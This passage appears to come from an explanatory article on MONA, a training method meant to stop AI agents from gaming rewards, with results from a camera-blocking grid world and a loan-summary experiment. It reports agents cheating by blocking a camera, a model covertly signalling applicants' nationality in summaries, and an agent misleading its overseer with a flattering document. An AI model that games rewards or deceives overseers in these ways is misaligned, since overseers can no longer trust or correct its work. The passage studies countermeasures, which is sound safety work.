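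A third test used a simple grid world in which an agent could cheat by blocking a camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the released data that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. That version used perfect approval scores, which no real overseer could provide. When Heath replaced them with scores from a trained model, the best agent still didn't cheat but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Its training was far shorter than in the original experiment, so the drop may be due more to the amount of training than to the method.

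MONA conflicts with hindsight feedback because its approval scores must not depend on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a second, fixed model made from the loan summaries, the first model again learned to signal nationality. They therefore expect foresight feedback, combined with other checks, to be safer for AI systems far more capable than people. In early 2025, they did not recommend MONA for existing systems, partly because it can stop an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand.

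MONA doesn't correct a distance effect, because the approval score is also a judgment about the distant future. An overseer who pays too little attention to the forty consents would approve each step toward the wetland. MONA also doesn't stop an agent from misleading the overseer with a single flattering document, the problem that hindsight simulation addresses. So if the town wants only a written plan, independent forecasts or simulated outcomes fit better. If the agent will also survey the landowners and manage the project, step-by-step approval becomes more useful, and the overseer could base it on forecasts from people who have no stake in the agent's success.
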